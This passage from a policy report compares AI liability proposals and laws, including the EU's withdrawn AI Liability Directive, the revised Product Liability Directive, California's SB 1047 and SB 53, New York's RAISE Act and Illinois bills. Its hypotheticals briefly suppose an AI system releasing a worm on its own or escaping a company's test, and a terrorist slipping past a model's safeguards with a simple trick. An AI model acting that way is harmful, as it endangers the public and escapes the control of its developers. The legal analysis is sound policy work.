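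For frontier developers, compulsory insurance remains a proposal by scholars and scientists. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, has called on governments to require liability insurance like that required for nuclear power. The best-known state measures rely on disclosure and outside review instead. California's frontier AI law requires companies to report their risks and safeguards, and the New York and Illinois laws require outside audits. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 to license private bodies that check AI systems, and Ohio has considered a similar bill. A minor bill to mandate insurance may have failed in committee, but no such bill has become prominent in the debate.

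Some people who want insurers to play a larger role do not call for a mandate. CSIS recommends incident data, clearer policies, independent checks and a backstop, but leaves the purchase of insurance voluntary. By January 2026, Trout himself was urging developers to form a mutual insurer, with compulsory cover as the fallback if they would not.

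## The European Union's attempt at AI liability rules

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for dangerous AI systems. Neither has become EU law. From December 2026, victims will instead be able to use revised rules on defective products, which cover AI but leave out most of what the Parliament wanted.

### What the Parliament requested

In 2020 the European Parliament passed a resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. In it, the Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law, and attached a complete draft regulation. The resolution did not create a right to sue, because the Parliament can only request a proposal, and the Commission normally has to make one before the Parliament and the member states' governments can adopt a law.

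The draft dealt with two kinds of operator. A frontend operator, such as a company that uses delivery robots, controls some of the risk of running the system and benefits from its use. A backend operator continuously defines the system's features and supplies data and essential support. A developer that runs its model on its own servers would probably be a backend operator, although the draft excluded backend operators already covered by product liability law.

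An autonomous system would count as high-risk if it had a significant potential to cause harm "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". But strict liability would generally apply only to systems on an official list, which the Parliament left blank for the Commission to fill in. Operators of listed systems would have to carry insurance, but would not be liable for harm caused by an extraordinary outside event (force majeure). Operators of other systems would be liable only if they were at fault, but they would have to prove that they had taken proper care.

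The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage and serious non-physical harm that causes economic loss. All victims of a single operation of a system would share these amounts. If one operation killed 300 people, their families would receive about €6,700 each. An operator facing a 1 in 1,000 chance of that accident would expect to pay €2,000, so liability under the draft would not justify spending €3,000 on a precaution that eliminated the risk. The preamble justifies the low caps by stating that they concern a single victim, which contradicts the article that makes all victims share them.

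The low caps would have made the insurance easy to buy, because no policy would have had to pay more than €3 million for one operation. By comparison, Trout's proposed mandate for frontier developers starts at about $2 billion. For mass accidents, the Parliament suggested that member states set up temporary compensation funds, but it didn't say who should pay into them.

Victims could generally still have brought product liability claims. But if the developer was also the system's only operator, the draft would have taken precedence over the product liability rules, and the caps might have protected the developer too. The Parliament compared operators to car owners, and its scheme would have worked reasonably well for a robot that hits a pedestrian but done almost nothing to deter a catastrophe.

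### The Commission's alternative

In September 2022 the European Commission responded with its own proposal, the *AI Liability Directive*. It kept fault (negligence or intentional wrongdoing) as the basis of liability but tried to make it easier to prove. The Parliament had wanted a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, but the Commission chose a directive, which each state has to write into its own law.

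The Commission had considered strict liability with compulsory insurance. In its public consultation, which drew 233 responses, citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported that option, but most businesses that responded thought strict liability disproportionate. The Commission decided to reconsider the question seven years after the directive entered into force, which would be five years after the member states' deadline for adopting it. It attributed the delay to differences between national legal traditions, and argued that AI products that could endanger the general public were not yet widely available.

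The directive would have helped claimants by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, as defined by the AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI. It would also have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system to behave as it did.

### An injured cyclist's claim

The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) gives the example of a company that ignores the instructions for its delivery drones. Suppose the drones' AI system counts as high-risk and the instructions forbid flights outside a mapped area, but the company sends a drone outside that area and it swerves into a cyclist.

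| What the cyclist has to show | Under ordinary fault rules | Under the proposed directive |
|---|---|---|
| The company broke the flight instructions | She has to prove it, perhaps without the flight records | The court can order the company to produce the records, and presumes a breach if the company disobeys |
| The breach made the drone swerve | She has to prove it | The court presumes it if it is reasonably likely |
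| The swerve injured her | She has to prove it | She has to prove it |

The directive would have helped most with the second step. Without the presumption, the cyclist would need an expert to explain how the drone's software would have behaved inside the mapped area. The presumption would instead require the company to show that its breach could not have caused the accident, for example because a broken sensor would have made the drone swerve wherever it was.

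To get the records before suing, the cyclist would first have to ask the company for them, be refused, and show the court that her claim was plausible. The court could order only necessary disclosure and would have to protect trade secrets. She would lose the presumption if the company showed that she had enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link herself. A breach unrelated to the accident, such as a failure to file a form, would not trigger the presumption.

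For the catastrophes that worry Weil, the directive's most important limit is in its preamble, which excludes cases where an AI system only gave information or advice and a human then decided to act on it. If a terrorist designed a pathogen with a model's advice, the families of his victims probably could not have used the directive. The Commission reasoned that causation is no harder to prove in such cases than in those without AI. That seems wrong in the terrorist's case, because the families would have to show that he could not have succeeded without the advice.

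A worm that an AI system released on its own would fit the directive better. But if the system was not high-risk, the victims would have no special right to the developer's records, and the court would apply the presumption only if it found causation excessively difficult to prove. The directive also did not address harm that exceeded what a company could pay.

### The withdrawal

Lawmakers set the proposal aside until they had adopted the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission sent them a version updated to match that law. In September the Parliament's research service recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT, and eventually replacing it with a liability regulation covering all software.

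Axel Voss, the German member behind the 2020 resolution, also led the Parliament's work on the directive. He worried that it overlapped with the new product liability rules, but according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, he thought those rules left enough loopholes to justify going ahead. Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) reports that on 21 January 2025 he set out a timetable to adopt the directive by February 2026. A six-week consultation opened on 3 February. Eight days later, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal.

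The Commission's official reason for withdrawing the directive was "no foreseeable agreement", a phrase that IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes from the annex to the Commission's work programme. The Commission added that it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. The annex, *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), uses the same words for an unrelated patent proposal, so the phrase explains little about the directive in particular.

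Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the programme, said that some proposals had been stuck for years and were unlikely to progress. That was only partly true of the liability proposal, which had been delayed mainly to wait for the AI Act. The European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*, records that members of the Legal Affairs Committee disagreed in December 2024 about whether the EU needed common rules, but that Poland, which chaired the meetings of national governments in early 2025, wanted to continue.

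The Commission also faced political pressure. According to LexisNexis, it added the directive to its list of withdrawals at the last moment, after pressure from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, and as part of a wider effort to simplify EU rules. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU had called for withdrawal in January, complaining of "unnecessary complexity", as Mondaq's *Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* reports. US Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's approach to regulating AI at a summit in Paris just before the announcement, but the timing alone can't show that his speech caused the withdrawal. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but says that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

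Virkkunen argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). In 2022 the Commission had argued the opposite, that companies would face 27 different liability regimes without the directive. Virkkunen's argument had some merit, because the directive would have set only a minimum and let states keep rules more favourable to victims. But withdrawing it left the existing differences in place, without a common minimum.

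Critics called the decision to withdraw the directive a "strategic mistake", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. Not all members of the European Parliament opposed the withdrawal. In May 2025 the Internal Market Committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, and urged the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejecting it. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published it on 6 October (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025).

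### What the revised product rules give victims

The main EU-wide liability law that remains for AI is the revised Product Liability Directive (*Directive 2024/2853*). Member states must apply it to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by its defective product even if the manufacturer was not at fault. The directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product, while American courts have not settled whether it is.

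Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and lost or corrupted data. The directive also gives courts powers similar to those in the withdrawn proposal. They can order companies to disclose evidence, and they can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. But these powers apply only to claims about defective products, so the cyclist could benefit from them only if the drone was defective and she sued its manufacturer. If the only problem was the delivery company's careless flying, she would have to rely on national negligence law, without the presumption that the Commission had proposed.

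The directive's liability without fault is also narrower than the strict liability Weil wants, because it applies only if the product was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The families of the terrorist's victims could argue that the model's safeguards were too weak. The developer could reply that its safeguards were as good as anyone could expect, or that the model had supplied only information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product.

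The developer might also use the development-risk defence, which frees a manufacturer from liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence would be weak if the developer already knew that users could get around its safeguards, but stronger if a model behaved dangerously in a way that no existing test could have revealed, which is the kind of accident strict liability is supposed to cover. States may depart from the defence under certain conditions. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it for most products. Victims of the same kind of accident could therefore be compensated in Finland but not in Germany.

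Businesses cannot claim under the directive, and individuals cannot claim for property they use only for work. If an AI-made worm disabled a power company's equipment, the company would have to sue under national law. The directive also does not require insurance or provide for punitive damages.

Member states generally cannot make their rules on defective products stricter than the directive. But the directive does not affect national liability rules based on other grounds, and its preamble mentions strict liability for operators who cause damage with genetically engineered organisms. A state could therefore probably still enact something like the Parliament's 2020 scheme on its own.

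In August 2026, less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three states that had written the directive into national law.

| Progress by August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Completed | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
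| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt their laws in the autumn. The drafts also differ on how much difficulty a victim must face before a court will presume a defect or causation. Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows it. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission for guidance on these presumptions.

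Delay matters to victims because a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a state puts it into national law. If Spain misses the deadline, someone injured in Madrid in 2027 by a defective AI system may have to sue the developer under the old rules, which did not clearly treat software as a product.

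## California's SB 1047 and its liability provisions

While the European Commission's liability proposal waited for the AI Act, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at AI catastrophes, in August 2024. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced it in February, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Most of its text sets out safety duties, but a developer that broke them and caused harm could have owed penalties and damages, so it was also a fairly cautious liability bill.

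### What developers would have owed

The final text of SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in computing power. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noted that no such model was yet known to exist.

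Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a safety and security protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

That last rule would have required courts to examine a developer's decision to release a model. Weil complains that they examine the developer's precautions but not this decision. The rule didn't apply to models that a developer was only training or reasonably testing, so it would not have covered the worm that escapes from a company's test. SB 1047's general duty to take reasonable care against critical harm would have covered it, because that duty began before training.

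The bill recognised four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
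- other grave harms of comparable severity

SB 1047 did not define "mass casualties." A pathogen that killed 300 people would surely have qualified, but a court would have had to decide whether one that killed 20 did.

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, an exclusion the ARCH Act lacks. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that the bill would still have covered harm from a model that pieced together a bioweapon from obscure virology papers. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the three advocacy groups that sponsored the bill.

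SB 1047 also did more than the ARCH Act to help prove causation. A developer had to record its safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep the records for five years after it withdrew the model. The developer had to take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace a critical harm to the model that caused it.

### Copies that other people modify

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care with their models and with "derivatives", which included copies that other people had downloaded and changed. Its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down covered only the copies they controlled. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described developers as liable for harm from models they directly control, which is narrower than the bill's duty of care.

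Anyone who retrained a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million became the developer of a new model and took on the duties for it. Below that level, the original developer was supposed to stay responsible, but the August amendments seem to have left a gap. They also added the $10 million figure to the definition of derivatives, so a copy retrained for less no longer clearly counted as a derivative. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for under $2.50.

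Read literally, the final definition therefore left out the cheapest and most likely kind of tampering. A court might well have ignored this drafting error, because the state could still have argued that the original model "materially enabled" the harm, and the bill required developers to plan for unsafe modifications.

### Who could sue, and for how much

Under the bill, only California's attorney general could sue a developer for penalties or damages, though employees could ask a court to stop retaliation against whistleblowers. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property, led to theft or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations.

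These penalties would have been small compared with the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose the model behind the pathogen that kills 300 people had cost $500 million in computing power. The first penalty could reach $50 million. At $10 million a life, the deaths would be a $3 billion loss, so the developer would pay less than 2% of the harm. The limit would be the same if 3 million people died.

Damages could have been much larger, but the bill was vague about them. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the March version provided for damages "to persons aggrieved". By July, Wiener had changed this to let the state recover "monetary damages". The final bill sent penalties to a state enforcement fund, but did not make clear whose losses the damages would cover or whether victims would receive the money.

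Victims could still have sued under existing law, which the bill expressly preserved. A breach of the bill's duties would probably have helped them prove negligence, as breaking an official safety rule usually does. The March version would have required a new state agency to draft jury instructions for suits by injured individuals, so Wiener evidently expected such suits.

The table compares the final bill with what advocates of liability want.

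| Element | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | No: a developer that complied and took reasonable care owed nothing |
| Private right of action for victims | No: they had to rely on existing tort law |
| Compulsory insurance | No |
| Punitive damages for uninsurable risks | No: California's ordinary rule applied, which requires malice, oppression or fraud |
| Liability for enabling someone else's crime | Yes, if the developer broke its duties and its model materially enabled the harm |
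| Protection against attempts to avoid liability | Yes, through limits on contracts and on the use of subsidiaries |

The bill voided contract terms that waived a developer's liability under it or shifted that liability to customers. A court could also make affiliated companies pay if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and that structure would prevent the state from recovering what the developer owed. Like the ARCH Act, the bill covered subsidiaries but not independent start-ups with little money.

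SB 1047 would have imposed a negligence standard enforced by the state. Brookings similarly argues that developers already owed reasonable care under tort law and that the bill mostly clarified what this meant for frontier models.

### The August amendments

Earlier versions of the bill relied more on enforcement before any harm occurred. On 15 August 2024, Wiener announced amendments that reduced this reliance. The table compares the 3 July text with the final one.

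| | 3 July | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | The developer had to take "reasonable care" |
| Penalties for developers | For any violation of the safety duties | Only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat |
| Court orders | Could include shutdown or deletion of the model, but only after harm or an imminent threat | Ordinary injunctions, with no express condition of harm |
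| Compliance reports | Under penalty of perjury | Ordinary statements to the attorney general |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, under an expanded board |

The final text replaced the July text's standard of "reasonable assurance", which concerned how confident a developer could be about the result, with "reasonable care", which concerns how the developer behaves. If no existing test could show whether a planned model could help design a pathogen, the developer might have been unable to write a lawful protocol under the July text, and so unable to start training. Under the final text, it could have started if a reasonable company would have done so with the tests available. The July standard was not strict liability either, because the text defined reasonable assurance as less than full or practical certainty. Brookings thinks the change probably reduced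 safety rigour but increased legal certainty, since courts have centuries of precedents on reasonable care.

The change to penalties probably mattered most in practice. Under the July text, a developer that had spent $200 million on computing power could have owed up to $20 million for skipping a required test, even if nothing went wrong. Under the final text, it would have owed a penalty only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. The state could still have fined auditors and the operators of large computing clusters without showing harm.

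Any death, injury or property damage from a violation could lead to a penalty, and the attorney general could seek an injunction before any harm occurred. Brookings therefore overstates the bill's limits when it says the attorney general could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. Calvin adds that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongs that threaten irreparable injury, so the attorney general would still have needed a serious case.

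Dropping the perjury penalty changed less, because prosecutors would have had to prove that an executive knew a statement was false, and developers would still have been subject to existing law on submitting false documents to the government under the final version.

The Frontier Model Division would have written safety guidance, advised the attorney general and drafted jury instructions. The final bill dropped the division and instead listed four factors for courts to consider when judging a developer's care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these was conclusive, so even an excellent protocol would not have guaranteed protection from liability.

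The fourth factor partly addresses Ramakrishnan's concern that lawsuits discourage companies from studying their models' dangers, because avoiding that research would itself have made a developer look careless.

### Anthropic's letter of July 2024

Several of the amendments followed proposals from Anthropic. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as it stood but promised to support it if the legislature accepted all of Anthropic's changes. The company wanted the state to stop prescribing precautions and concentrate on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes".

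Under Anthropic's plan, developers would publish safety protocols, but the state would not decide what went into them. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer failed to publish or follow a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, the developer would share liability if its protocol fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the disaster, even if someone else had misused the model.

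Anthropic justified that last part by contrasting a model with a laptop. A laptop maker cannot realistically stop a terrorist from using its machine to plan an attack, but a developer can in principle train a model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. This was a real concession, because American courts are divided on liability for enabling someone else's crime.

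Anthropic asked for less enforcement before harm and more reliance on liability afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the whole industry opposed liability as such. However, it accepted liability based on fault, and it described the bill as mostly strengthening and clarifying existing tort law. It did not propose strict liability, a private right of action or compulsory insurance. It also asked legislators to delete the catch-all category of other grave harms, which would have narrowed developers' potential liability. The company would have avoided most penalties that could apply before any harm occurred, in exchange for clearer liability after a disaster that might never happen.

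Anthropic argued that liability after a catastrophe would directly encourage companies to prevent one, but it did not address developers that couldn't pay the damages. It also saw an advantage in letting sceptics ignore risks they didn't believe in "at their own peril", though ignoring those risks would endanger other people too.

Wiener accepted much of what Anthropic wanted. He removed the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause, and an unrelated rule on uniform pricing, and he made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care. But he kept the catch-all category, the identity checks on customers of large computing clusters, and the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days.

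Anthropic (2024) wrote in a second letter in August that considering the protocols when assessing liability gave companies "real incentives" to take foreseeable risks seriously. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the company still disliked the state's new power to set binding requirements for auditors.

### What the opponents objected to

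OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August and called for federal regulation instead. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that only a clear federal framework would preserve America's lead over rivals such as China. He also feared that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions. Kwon's main argument was about which government should act, so a federal law with the same liability rules would have satisfied it.

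Meta's objections concerned liability more directly. Rob Sherman, the company's deputy chief privacy officer, warned that the bill would endanger open-source models and "rely on standards that do not exist", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Publishing a model's weights would indeed have been riskier for a company that owed a duty of care over copies it no longer controlled. Brookings accepts that the bill would have discouraged publication if juries found the release of a dangerous model unreasonable, but notes that existing negligence law may do the same. The lack of agreed standards is also a problem in ordinary negligence cases.

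Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, since a developer cannot switch off copies that other people hold. Her objection concerned a safety duty, and it had some basis because the July text limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control in one place but not in another. The August amendments fixed the inconsistency.

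A group of Caltech researchers called the degree of confidence the bill demanded "virtually impossible". Brookings replies that the bill required only reasonable assurance at that point. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, had made a similar but fairer complaint in April about the March version. Under that version, a developer could avoid the bill's main safeguards only by certifying that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. But a developer that couldn't certify this could still train the model if it adopted the safeguards and no unreasonable risk remained.

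The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz attacked the liability provisions most directly. Its letter of 2 August (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024) disputed Wiener's claim that developers already faced liability under existing law. The firm argued that contracts between developers and users usually bar negligence claims for purely financial loss, and that the bill would add burdensome duties, large penalties and court-ordered shutdowns. It was right that this would be new liability, since no existing law imposed a penalty based on the cost of training a model. But its argument about contracts hardly applies to catastrophes, because people who die in a pandemic have no contract with the developer and their losses are not purely financial.

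The firm also claimed, wrongly, that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The July text applied a developer's duties only to someone who retrained the model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. As evidence that many companies would soon cross that threshold, the firm counted three existing models above it, but their developers had trained them from scratch, which had a separate threshold of 10²⁶. The firm was right that the July text set no minimum cost for retraining, and the August amendments added one.

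Critics made their most exaggerated claims about prison. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener answered that "good faith mistakes are not perjury", and Brookings confirms that perjury under California law requires a knowing falsehood. Andreessen Horowitz complained, more plausibly, that lawyers would tell executives to list every conceivable danger, which would make the reports less informative.

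The firm's constitutional objection concerned state power rather than liability. The firm complained that the bill would apply to developers with no connection to California. The complaint had some basis in the text, since even the final definition of a developer doesn't mention the state.

In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, U.S. Representative Zoe Lofgren told Wiener that she supported some of the bill's provisions. She also cited a federal report on open models and Meta's decision not to release a model in the EU.

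### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. After the August amendments, the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Kris Yotam's wiki, which reproduces Wikipedia's article on the bill. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters* gives the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, possibly an early count. Opposition in the Senate grew despite Wiener's concessions, and the Assembly's 48 votes were fewer than the 54 needed to override a veto.

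Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a company was using a model in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

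The first complaint was accurate, since the bill did not cover cheap models, however dangerous. The second was partly right because a large model that only did simple tasks would still have needed a protocol and an annual audit, but the developer's duty of care concerned only critical harms.

In his veto message, Newsom did not object to liability. He never used the word, and he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which is a much weaker argument against liability than against safety rules. A regulator must choose which models to inspect in advance, but a court can wait to see which ones cause harm. A law that made any developer pay for catastrophic harm, whatever its model had cost to train, would have met that objection.

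Liability may have influenced the governor's veto in ways he did not mention, since a veto message need not give all of his reasons. He did reject waiting for a catastrophe before acting, and called for "proactive guardrails". After the veto he convened a group of experts (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied on disclosure.

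## Disclosure laws and proposals to limit liability

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to pay for a catastrophe. New York and Illinois had adopted close copies by July 2026. Meanwhile, lawmakers in Illinois, California and Congress proposed to protect developers from tort claims that victims could already bring.

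### What the three state laws require

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) puts most of its duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it tests for catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model and protects the model's weights. Each must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, report serious incidents to the state, and avoid misleading statements about the risks.

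| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
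| Who can seek that penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Private right of action for victims | Not mentioned | Expressly none | Expressly none |
| Existing tort claims | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |

Illinois was the first state to require audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The developer pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the House voted 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

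None of these laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. Suppose a developer publishes an honest but weak framework and follows it, and a terrorist then uses its model to make the pathogen that kills 300 people. The developer would owe no penalty in any of the three states. If it had skipped a test it had promised in its framework, its first penalty could reach $1 million, compared with a $3 billion loss from the deaths. Changes to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

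A company can be penalized for breaking its own framework, which also gives it a reason to promise less in it. An Illinois auditor could report that the company had kept its promises, but the law doesn't require the auditor to decide whether those promises were adequate.

### What the laws say about lawsuits

SB 53 provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". This is a savings clause, which keeps a statute from displacing other law. New York and Illinois use the same words. The families of the 300 victims could therefore still sue the developer for negligence in all three states.

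New York and Illinois also include a clause to stop victims from suing over a breach of the statute itself. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* provides that nothing in it shall "establish a private right of action associated with violations of this Act". New York's clause uses the words "establish, authorize or create". California's SB 53 has no such clause, but it allows only the attorney general to seek its penalties and gives victims no claim of their own. California does allow employees to sue if they suffer retaliation for whistleblowing.

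A breach could still help the families prove negligence. If the developer's framework promised an outside test of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, and the developer skipped it, the families could argue that the developer had ignored a precaution it considered reasonable. A late incident report would help them much less, since the delay would not have caused the deaths. New York's law preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

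The families might benefit more from the records that the laws make companies keep. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so the families couldn't get one by asking the state. But that exemption doesn't by itself prevent a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy. In Illinois, the developer must publish a redacted audit report and keep the full version until five years after it withdraws the model. This requirement partly addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that the fear of lawsuits discourages companies from creating damaging records, because the developer can't refuse the audit, although it can still avoid research that its framework doesn't promise.

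### The duty that New York removed

New York's legislature passed a much stronger bill in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and barred them from releasing a model if doing so would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a weapon of mass destruction, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it.

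These duties resembled those in SB 1047, but the state could have sought penalties before anyone was hurt. The attorney general could have asked for up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and for a court order blocking the release.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed this text, with both duties intact, on 19 December 2025. According to the law firm Davis Polk, she did so on condition that the legislature pass amendments she had already negotiated. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the whole article and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53, which omitted both duties. Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

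Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* rightly describes the law's core transparency requirements as largely intact, but the amendments also removed the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. That weakened the state's powers more than victims' claims. Even under the June text, the families of the 300 would have had to bring a negligence claim and show that the risk was unreasonable. Removing the ban deprived them of a useful statutory rule to cite, but it also took away the attorney general's power to stop a dangerous release or penalise it before a disaster.

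### How SB 3444 would have protected developers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), better known as SB 3444, would have taken away the negligence claim that these three laws preserve. State senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill on 4 February 2026. Under it, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

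The bill defined critical harm much as New York's June text did, with the same thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The protocol had to cover areas including tests for foreseeable critical harms, risk thresholds, safeguards and security for model weights (PPC Land, 2026). The developer could redact trade secrets. A developer could also qualify for the shield by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules for the most powerful models, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

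Suppose the developer in the pathogen case had published both documents. The terrorist got past the developer's safeguards with a simple trick that a competent tester would have found. The table covers the case where the families can prove the trick made the attack possible.

| What the developer did | Ordinary negligence law | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested carefully and could not reasonably have found the trick | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |
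| Tested carelessly and missed the trick | Owes damages | Owes nothing |
| Found the trick, understood the danger and released the model anyway | Owes damages, perhaps including punitive damages | Owes damages, because this was probably reckless |

SB 3444 would have changed the result in the second row, the ordinary negligence case. Recklessness generally requires knowing about a serious risk and disregarding it, so a company that tested too little would have been safer from lawsuits than one that tested thoroughly and then made a bad decision. The duty to publish a protocol would have limited this problem, but a protocol can describe tests too weak to find much.

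The threshold would also have produced strange incentives. If a careless developer's model helped kill 90 people and seriously injured nobody else, the shield would not have applied, and at $10 million a life the developer could have owed $900 million. If the same carelessness helped kill 120 people, the developer would have owed nothing. A precaution that reduced the deaths from 120 to 90 could therefore have cost the company $900 million. The ARCH Act, by contrast, imposes strict liability once deaths reach 100.

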